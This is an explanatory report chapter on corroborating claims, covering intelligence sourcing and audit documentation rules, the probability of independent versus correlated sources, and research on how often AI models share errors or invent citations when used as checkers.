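Neither European law requires a reviewer to find out whether two sources share an origin. American intelligence rules come closer, partly because of a failure before the Iraq war. An Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named "Curveball", described mobile factories for biological weapons. German intelligence passed almost 100 of his reports to the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, but the CIA had no access to him. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the factories to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. The Silberman-Robb Commission, the presidential inquiry into the failure, recorded that American investigators found no evidence of them after the invasion.

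Many reports supported the claim, but they came from very few original sources. Powell also mentioned three other informants, one of them a defector whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, notes that both major official investigations found that the CIA had relied principally on Curveball.

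In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, the American intelligence agencies also expressed confidence in their judgements without explaining why. The National Intelligence University describes how this estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require evaluations of intelligence reports. Two directives followed in 2007, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, revised both in 2015.

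Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered note wherever a judgement depends on a source. They should cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. If a source may change or disappear, as a web page can, their agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis, an agency may issue a report without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days.

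Such notes alone might have made Curveball look stronger, because 100 correctly numbered reports resemble 100 sources. The directive's better remedy is the "source summary statement", a short account of the evidence as a whole in which analysts should explain which sources matter most to the main judgements and which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. James Pavitt, who had run the CIA's human spying operations, told the commission that he knew of problems with the handling of Curveball but did not know that Curveball was the dominant source for the biological weapons assessments. He could have learned this from a good summary statement. But ODNI only "strongly encourages" these statements and does not require them.

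Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and explain their uncertainty. They must express probability in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent. They may not state a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because the two measure different things. Under these rules, an analyst in 2002 might have judged the mobile factories "likely" and said in a separate sentence that confidence was low because the claim rested on an informant whom no American analyst had questioned.

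Neither directive sets a minimum number of sources. Analysts must cite a report, but they don't have to record who tested its claims or what the test showed. The commission faced this lack of records when it tried to establish who had known of the doubts about Curveball. CIA officers recalled warning the agency's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, but both men told the commission they did not recall the warnings. Dated notes of the warnings would have settled the matter. They might not have changed the decision, since the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* describes officials who ignored several warnings and punished critics inside the agency.

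Each agency evaluates its own reports against the standards in Directive 203. ODNI runs a wider programme of reviews and prepares the findings for Congress, so the people a report describes have no part in checking it.

ODNI has since extended these rules to AI. Federal News Network reported that a December 2024 standard explains how to cite AI-generated material. According to a practitioner's summary by Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so to judge its output, readers need enough detail about the model and how the analyst used it. If a data supplier resells someone else's information, the citation should also identify the original owner and any changes. Likewise, a chatbot's summary of three reports passes on their information and does not count as a fourth source.

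Another directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI. Agencies must normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Where relevant, they must also design their systems so that analysts can follow Directives 203 and 206. Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that agencies use lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

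### Financial audit

Auditors, unlike intelligence analysts, must document the checking itself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires an audit file to clearly show that the work was done, who did it, who reviewed it and when. The file must also let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. The wording of this test in the Federal Register (2004) is almost the same.

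International Standard on Auditing 230 (ISA 230), which the UK and many other countries have adopted, contains a very similar test. Its guidance adds that an auditor's oral explanations are not adequate support on their own. For example, it is not enough for a team to say that it compared a bank balance with the bank's letter if the file has no record of the comparison.

Neither standard specifies how many sources to use. Auditors gather more evidence where the risk is higher, and they generally give more weight to evidence from outside the company. The standards also don't require an independent check. A reviewer normally reads the first auditor's working paper, including its conclusion, so the review is primed by that conclusion.

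How soon auditors complete a file also matters, because memories fade and auditors may be tempted to fill gaps later. The PCAOB proposed cutting the time auditors have to assemble the final file from 45 days to 14. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents audit firms, supported the change if firms had time to prepare, and the PCAOB adopted it in 2024.

Auditors who expect an inspection may be tempted to alter their records. *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (Center for Audit Quality, 2016) cites a PCAOB warning from that year against improperly altering audit documentation in connection with an inspection or investigation. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Among other things, its staff had altered finished audit work after obtaining stolen information about which audits the PCAOB planned to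 inspect. The changes would have made the files look better to an inspector without improving the audits themselves.

PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46 per cent in 2023. In each deficient audit, the firm had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion. At the Big Four's American firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent.

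Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits may be lower than two in five. A gap in a file can mean that nobody did the work or that somebody did it without recording it, and it does not show that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, many files still fall short, although audit has had a detailed documentation standard for two decades, with a named reviewer and a real prospect of inspection. Organisations that introduce a verification form for AI output usually have much weaker enforcement.

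The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, has begun to apply these principles to AI. In June 2025 it published guidance with a worked example of an AI tool in an audit and an explanation of how firms might document such tools. At the same time it reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools, and found that they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. An audit file can therefore show that a team used an approved tool even though the firm has not measured whether the tool helps auditors find errors.

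The table compares the rules on the four points.

| Rule | Must anyone check the claim? | How many people or sources? | Must they record the check? | Who inspects the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Yes, before acting; law can exempt police and border authorities | Two people; no second source | Only the checkers' names | National authorities |
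| AI Act, other high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | No duty to check each output | No number | No, only an automatic log | National authorities |
| GDPR and regulators' guidance (now) | A person must genuinely assess the case, or the limits on automated decisions apply | One person able to change the decision | How far people are involved; in the UK, also challenges and changes | Data protection authorities |
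| US intelligence Directives 203 and 206 (now) | Analysts must assess and describe their sources | No number | No, only a source record | The agencies and ODNI, with findings for Congress |
| AS 1215 and ISA 230 (now) | Yes, under related auditing standards | Usually one person and a reviewer; no fixed number of sources | Yes: work, evidence, conclusions, names and dates | Audit regulators |

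## How much a second source adds: the probability theory

The AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a biometric match. How much the second confirmation adds depends on how reliable each confirmation is and how often both are wrong at once. Given those figures, we can use probability theory to calculate the added value exactly.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Suppose a doctor's letter reports a claimant's return to work 90 per cent of the time when she has gone back, and wrongly reports a return 20 per cent of the time when she has not. A letter reporting a return is then 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if she has gone back as if she has not. This figure is called the likelihood ratio.

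Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines this ratio with what the assessor believed beforehand. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

An assessor who starts from even odds, 1 to 1, moves to 4.5 to 1 after one letter. That is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82 per cent. If a second, equally reliable doctor independently reports the same thing, the odds rise to 20.25 to 1. A third such report raises them to about 91 to 1.

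| Independent reports | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| One | 82% | 33% |
| Two | 95% | 69% |
| Three | 99% | 91% |

A two-source rule therefore works much better for some claims than for others. A claim that was improbable to begin with still has nearly a one-in-three chance of being false after two good sources confirm it.

A source's failure to mention an event is also evidence. With these figures, a doctor fails to mention a return 10 per cent of the time if it happened and 80 per cent of the time if it did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of one-eighth. If an assessor starts at even odds, and one letter reports a return while a second, independent letter does not, the probability of a return should be 36 per cent, but an assessor who collects only supporting passages would put it at 82 per cent.

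### When the second source copies the first

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are independent. In Dana Holt's file, the physiotherapist took the remark about part-time work from the GP. If a physiotherapist always repeats what the GP wrote, the second letter will report a return to work whether or not there was one. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 82 per cent however many such letters arrive. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a novice who counts the followers learns nothing beyond the guru's opinion.

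The assessor often does not know whether the physiotherapist copied the GP. Suppose there is an even chance that he or she did. Once the GP has reported a return, the physiotherapist will report it too with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if it is true, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The second letter's likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, and the two letters together give a probability of about 88 per cent. Asking the physiotherapist where the remark came from would raise this to 95 per cent if it was independent, or return it to 82 per cent if it was copied.

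### When agreement should raise confidence

Sources can lose independence without copying one another. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) describes an imaginary murder inquiry with three sources. One says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together well, but that is little evidence that it is true if the sources agreed on it beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. An assessor reading the file could easily miss the second problem, because the statements differ and so don't look copied.

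Bovens and Hartmann call a report independent if, given whether the fact it reports is true, no other report or fact changes its probability. Independent sources can still agree most of the time because they are reporting on the same facts, so what matters is whether they agree when they are wrong.

They also require the sources to be partly reliable. A source that never reports a falsehood needs no corroboration. One that reports a claim equally often whether it is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, and philosophers have argued over whether agreement among such sources is evidence. C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 that each witness needs at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence is enough, because with sufficient agreement the truth is the only available explanation. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved Lewis right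 under the standard definitions. In the simplest case, where the witnesses all report the same thing, the proof amounts to multiplying the odds by 1 repeatedly. Michael Huemer, who had published an earlier proof of this kind, later doubted the definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

Agreement on something specific is striking, which makes BonJour's view tempting. Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, gives the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them called Smith. Suppose that each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Such a witness is nine times as likely to name Smith if he is guilty as if he is innocent. One witness naming Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 10 to 50 per cent, and a second independent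 witness raises it to 90. With a hundred suspects and the same witnesses, two who agree would raise it from 1 to 99 per cent. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by Bovens and Hartmann, calls this kind of reasoning "too-odd-not-to-be-true".

For the same reason, two independent documents that give the same seven-digit sum support each other more than two that both answer "yes". A match on a long number is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it can still result from copying or a common source.

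Conclusions are harder to draw when different claims merely fit together. Bovens and Hartmann, and later Olsson, proved that however fit is measured, a better-fitting set of claims is not always more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent, partly reliable and otherwise comparable. Critics dispute what "otherwise comparable" should include. The encyclopedia also describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere, which suggest that better-fitting sets are usually more probable. That gives an assessor some reason to trust a coherent set of witness statements, but little reason to trust a coherent AI memo, because one system wrote all of it. Lewis made the same point about novels, which can be perfectly coherent without being evidence of anything.

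### The effective number of sources

With many sources, tracing every link between them may be impractical. Statisticians instead summarise the dependence with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if one source's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if they always err together. If *n* sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the effective number of independent sources is:

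effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) derive this from the variance of the sources' average error, or how much that average fluctuates from one claim to the next. For independent sources, the variance is inversely proportional to *n*. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the average fluctuates as much as it would with a smaller number of independent sources.

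| Sources | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *n* shows where the limit comes from:

effective number = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the result approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for a panel of AI models. At that correlation, adding more similar models can never raise the result above about 2.6. In the example of the physiotherapist who may have copied, *r* is 0.5, so the two letters count as about 1.3.

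The effective number describes only how much the average error varies. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority will be right. Real sources are also rarely equally accurate or equally correlated.

An average can also hide a rare failure that affects every source at once. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) used the example of a police line-up. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent. They also assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 per cent when three witnesses out of three identify the suspect. With ten out of ten it falls to about 59 per cent, because even if the suspect is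 guilty, some of the ten should fail to pick him, so a unanimous result suggests that something is wrong with the line-up.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for adding more opinions is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group choosing by majority between two answers, one of them correct. If each member is right with the same probability, above one-half, and their judgements are independent, then larger groups (of odd size, to avoid ties) are more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, 68 per cent in a group of five and about 98 per cent in a group of 101.

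Even when the theorem holds, quality can matter more than numbers, since one source that is right 95 per cent of the time is more reliable than those five together. The larger difficulty is that sources may not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes are not necessarily independent just because the voters did not influence each other. A secret ballot prevents influence, but the voters may still share evidence, concepts and methods, or sit in the same hot room. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence violates Condorcet's independence assumption in arguably every courtroom and in many expert panels.

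Assessors who read the same claim file have this problem. Suppose the file is sound in 90 per cent of cases, and each assessor judges those cases correctly 80 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent the file is misleading, perhaps because a letter is missing, and each assessor is right only 20 per cent of the time. A single assessor is right in 74 per cent of all cases, and a majority of three in about 82 per cent. However many assessors are added, the majority cannot be right in more than 90 per cent of cases. In the misleading cases, adding assessors makes the result worse, because most of a large group will almost certainly choose the wrong answer.

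One proposed repair requires independence only among cases with the same evidence and circumstances. The theorem then holds only if people are right more often than not in every kind of case, including misleading ones, which is implausible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) start from weaker assumptions and conclude only that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. For a claim file, a second reader is therefore usually worth having, but a document from outside the file may be the only way to exceed the 90 per cent limit.

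### Two checkers

The same reasoning applies to people who look for errors. Suppose an AI system produces 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a checker catches 80 per cent of the false ones. On average, 2 get through. A second checker who is equally good and fully independent catches 80 per cent of those, leaving 0.4. If the second checker misses whatever the first missed, 2 remain and the second salary has bought nothing. Between those extremes, the number of errors left is:

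errors left = 0.4 + 1.6*r*

Here *r* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. A correlation of 0.25 doubles the expected number of remaining errors to 0.8. Checkers can reach that correlation without communicating. Suppose five of the ten false claims are easy and both checkers always catch them, while the other five depend on badly scanned letters and each checker catches only 60 per cent of them. Each checker still catches 80 per cent overall, but an average of 0.8 hard claims get past both.

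So keeping Tom Okafor away from Priya Nair's form removes one cause of shared errors but leaves others in place. Giving him a different task, such as reading the file for evidence that the memo omits, might help more. If he were especially good at finding what she misses, the correlation would be negative and fewer than 0.4 errors would remain. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each checker wrongly challenges 5 per cent of the 90 true claims, one checker challenges 4.5 of them on average and two independent checkers challenge 8.8 between them. Somebody has to look at each of those claims again.

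Disagreement between checkers is useful evidence that the second check is real. Two independent checkers who each catch 80 per cent of false claims should disagree on about 32 per cent of them. If they check ten false claims, the chance that they agree on all ten is about 2 per cent. An organisation can apply this test only if it keeps both checkers' forms as they were before the checkers compared them.

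### Finding the real values

The figures of 90, 20 and 80 per cent in these examples are invented. Probability theory can be used to calculate what follows from a catch rate and a correlation, but not to find their values for a particular office. Both values may change when the AI system or the type of case changes.

A manager can estimate how many errors two checkers missed from the overlap in their results, but the estimate will be too low if the checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there are 100 false claims and each checker finds 80. If the checkers are independent, they would find 64 of the same claims. The second has then found 80 per cent of what the first found, so the manager could infer that each finds 80 per cent of everything, and correctly estimate the total at 100. But if half the errors are easy to find and half hard, as above, the overlap rises to 68 and the same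 method gives a total of about 94. The checkers have found 92 between them, so the manager would think they had missed 2 when they had missed 8. If they always miss the same errors, the manager would estimate that they had missed none.

A better estimate requires claims already known to be true or false. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure AI judges' accuracy and shared mistakes, and planted errors can do the same for human checkers. Measuring the correlation between checkers takes many more planted errors than measuring their catch rate, because errors that both checkers miss are rare. With 100 planted errors, independent checkers would both miss 4 on average, and checkers with a correlation of 0.25 would both miss 8. Six shared misses would be about equally likely in either case.

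## Tests of AI models as a second source or as a checker

An office can calculate what a second check adds only if it knows how often both checkers miss the same errors. Researchers have measured this for AI models, which are attractive as second checkers because they cost little and answer in seconds. An assessor like Priya Nair could paste a claim from one company's model into another company's model, see that the second model agrees, and write "confirmed by second model" in the verification record. She could also use an AI agent, a model that runs searches and opens documents over many steps, to look up every reference.

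Even the newest commercial models in these studies, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, already have successors. Exact error rates soon go out of date, but patterns that recur across several generations of models are more likely to hold.

### Agreement between models as corroboration

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. To isolate shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) considers only multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and reports how often they picked the same wrong answer. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another, it was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent by chance. These models, which include Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, are now several generations old.

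Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98 per cent of the time. If instead the second model fails on 60 per cent of the questions the first gets wrong, and then picks the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, as on the second leaderboard, an answer they agree on is right only 91 per cent of the time. The second model still helps, since the first alone is right 80 per cent of the time, but agreed answers are wrong more than four times as often as with independent models.

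Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to share more errors. However, using models from two companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

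More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging despite their surface differences, but they did not test the cause. Part of the explanation may be that the few mistakes strong models make are concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Whatever the cause, the errors of the two best models may be less independent than those of two mediocre ones, though the best models will make fewer mistakes overall.

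The researchers also used one model's answers to mark another's, which is close to what an automated checker does. Models weaker than the marking model got marks that were too high, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the marking model gave the same one.

Forecasts produce a similar result. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models count as:

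3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

An office that averaged the three forecasts would gain little over using one. But the figure doesn't show that the models reasoned alike, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Three forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because none of them could foresee the results.

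Legal questions are closer to the claims in a case file. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 came next, and newer versions have replaced all three. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one.

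The vote lost partly because of shared errors, but also because it gave Cohere's Command R, which scored 57.7 per cent, the same weight as Gemini. Some of the shared errors came from flawed questions. A few questions depended on a document that the models had not received, and one offered "thirty percent (10%)" as an answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested how well models judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task even closer to Nair's work. Its panel of nine models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also superseded. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have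 been right 99.99 per cent. Giving more weight to the better judges closed little of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

The human annotators disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But people shared fewer errors than the models did, with an effective number of 5.8 on the same dataset.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

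No vote can produce the right answer if every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. In a separate test of 18 models, all failed on the same 5 of 63 programming problems. The rates are uncertain because there were so few failures, and the plausible range for mathematics is 3 to 8 per cent.

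Comparing models in pairs cannot show how often they are all wrong on the same question. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. If either none or exactly two of the models are wrong on each question, with all four possible patterns equally likely, the three are never all wrong together. If either exactly one or all three are wrong on each question, again with equally likely patterns, they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions. The pairwise results are the same in both cases. In Chen's mathematics test, estimates based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on about 2 per cent of the problems, less than half the true figure.

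The form of the question also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. For each question, at least one model was right when given options, but all the models failed on the same 10 questions without them. Claims in a memo come without options, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel of models look safer than it is. However, Chen used five AI models to grade the answers given without options, and those graders could share errors too.

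Letting models discuss their answers may only hide the errors they share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), 15 small and medium-sized models estimated quantities that nobody would know exactly. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7 per cent, because the copies tended to err in the same direction. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team of models by 93 per cent but left the shared error almost unchanged. Someone reading the debate log would see the team reach consensus, although its answer had hardly improved. Larger models may benefit more from discussion.

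### Choosing a different kind of model

If shared errors are the problem, an obvious remedy is to choose a second model from another family, meaning another developer's line of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept shares *p* and *q* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share that both accept is:

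*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other accepts 5 per cent. Both would accept 0.5 per cent if they erred independently, and about 2.1 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.25. They could not both accept more than 5 per cent, because the better model rejects the other 95 per cent. An office can therefore reduce shared errors by using less similar models or better ones.

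Gorbett and colleagues compared the two approaches using 15 models that anyone can download and inspect. They judged claims partly from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, the share rose slightly. Accuracy seems to be the better guide for choosing a second model.

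They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answer. The checker gives each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake. Nair could ask whether Dana Holt's stricter test began before 1 July 2026, and then ask separately whether it began on or after that date. However, a model that had counted from the wrong day would probably answer "before" both times, and because those answers are consistent, the check would miss the error.

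To find such consistent errors, the researchers trained a detector on the models' internal activity. When the detector compared a false claim with a true one, both accepted by both models, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time. On unfamiliar datasets this fell to between 64 and 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Customers of commercial models could not use the detector, because they usually see only the output.

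### Where combining models helps

Combining models helps most when they are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. Chen compared a mixed group of similarly accurate models with repeated answers from the single best one, and the mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. The advantage on mathematics was smaller and could have been due to chance. Chen also tested every trio from a pool of 15 models of unequal quality. On hard questions, the trio's vote scored an average of 10 points below its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

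A vote is also useful to an office that does not know which model is best for its kind of case. The 15 models in the Colombian test averaged about 75 per cent, so their vote was nearly ten points better than a model chosen at random, and it beat 11 of them. But an office with a few hundred questions whose answers it knows could use them to find the best model, which would do better than the vote.

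Disagreement may be the most useful result of asking several models, because it is a reasonable way to decide what to check first. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. They split on the other 205, and a person could have concentrated on those. But agreement is a poor reason to skip checking a claim that would end someone's income, since unanimous answers were wrong up to 5 per cent of the time in this test and 9 per cent of the time in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

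A second model contributes more if it brings new evidence. Nair found the wrong date in her memo because she opened the policy, and asking another model that had not read clause 4.2 would not have replaced that check. Manrique and colleagues conclude that more reliable answers must come from better models or authoritative sources, not from consensus. An agent that opens documents can supply such evidence, at least for references.

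### Agents that check references

The most detailed test of such agents is by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They assembled 1,300 short legal texts: 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in American appeal courts before 2022, and 300 AI-written summaries of what courts had decided. They then planted errors in half of the excerpts. The dataset has five types of error:

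- a case that does not exist
- a real reference attached to the wrong case name
- a wrong page number
- a quotation with a word or two changed
- a real case that does not support the claim

They tested the agents on 390 of the texts. Each agent first listed the citations, quotations and legal claims in a text. It then searched CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, opened the opinions it found, and used the web if necessary. After each step it updated a list of what it had classed as correct, false or still pending. It could take up to 30 steps, and the version running on GPT-5 used 15.3 on average, although half of the texts contained no more than two citations.

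The GPT-5 agent found 84.4 per cent of the errors, a measure called recall. Without search tools, GPT-5 found 58.2 per cent. The agent's F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), was only 55.0 per cent. The precision follows from these two figures:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.55 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41

About 59 per cent of its flags were therefore false alarms. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. It raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors. The table shows each system's expected results for every 100 errors in the texts.

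| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58 | 42 | about 100 |
| GPT-5 agent | 84 | 16 | about 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | about 20 |

Claude Code has the better F1 score, at 68.8 per cent, but which checker is better depends on the office. The GPT-5 agent is preferable if a clerk can dismiss a false alarm in a minute and a missed error could lose a client the case. Claude Code may catch more errors in practice if the clerk has to order each opinion from a paid service, or begins to ignore the flags because most are wrong. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and Opus 4.8.

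The GPT-5 agent found every non-existent case and every mismatched name. It also found 95 per cent of the altered quotations and 83 per cent of the misrepresented cases, but only 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers. Free copies of American opinions often lack the official page numbers, which commercial publishers supply. A more capable model could not fix this without access to those numbers.

Gaps in the free database also caused false alarms. The test texts contained 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. The GPT-5 agent flagged a quarter of them as false, Claude Code about 11 per cent, and an agent using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash 66 per cent. The weaker models seem to have treated a failed search as proof that the case did not exist. The right answer for these citations would have been Nair's "cannot tell".

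In one example, the GPT-5 agent could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* on CourtListener, so it searched the web, found another court document that cited the case, and marked the citation as correct. That was reasonable for a case from 2006, but the agent relied on a secondhand report rather than a primary source. As invented citations spread through court filings, a second document containing the same citation becomes weaker evidence that the case exists. A useful record would therefore include both the agent's verdict and the name of the document it opened.

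The test probably overstates how well the agents would check real briefs, for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues created non-existent cases by citing series of law reports that do not exist, while an AI-written brief may cite a real series with a plausible volume and page. Second, about a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error. If only 4 of the 100 citations in a brief were wrong, and Claude Code flagged correct citations at the same rate as in the test, it would find two or three of the errors and raise about six false alarms, so most of its flags would be wrong.

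The GPT-5 agent found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before language models were in common use, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. It is already useful for listing citations for a person to check. It is less useful for confirming that citations are correct, since it missed about one in six errors overall and nearly half of the wrong page numbers.

### How often models invent references

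The workload of such a checker depends on how often models invent references. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models, each the default for free users in its time. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25 per cent of their case citations. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers counted a citation as invented only if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference, so these figures exclude real cases cited for something they do not support.

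Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less famous. This may partly explain the increase, since less famous cases appear far less often than landmark ones in a model's training text. It also gives the checker more cases to look up, and obscure ones are harder to find.

Rates in medicine are much higher. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The models named a paper that does not exist in 55.4 per cent of responses, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3 per cent. The task was harder than writing a brief, because a model had to find a paper for a particular sentence rather than choose a convenient one. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference had itself been invented,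 so a suitable paper may not have existed.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10.2 per cent of all responses, but largely because it declined to answer 52.1 per cent of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3 per cent of the references. A refusal is much better for a checker than an invented reference, because a missing reference is obvious.

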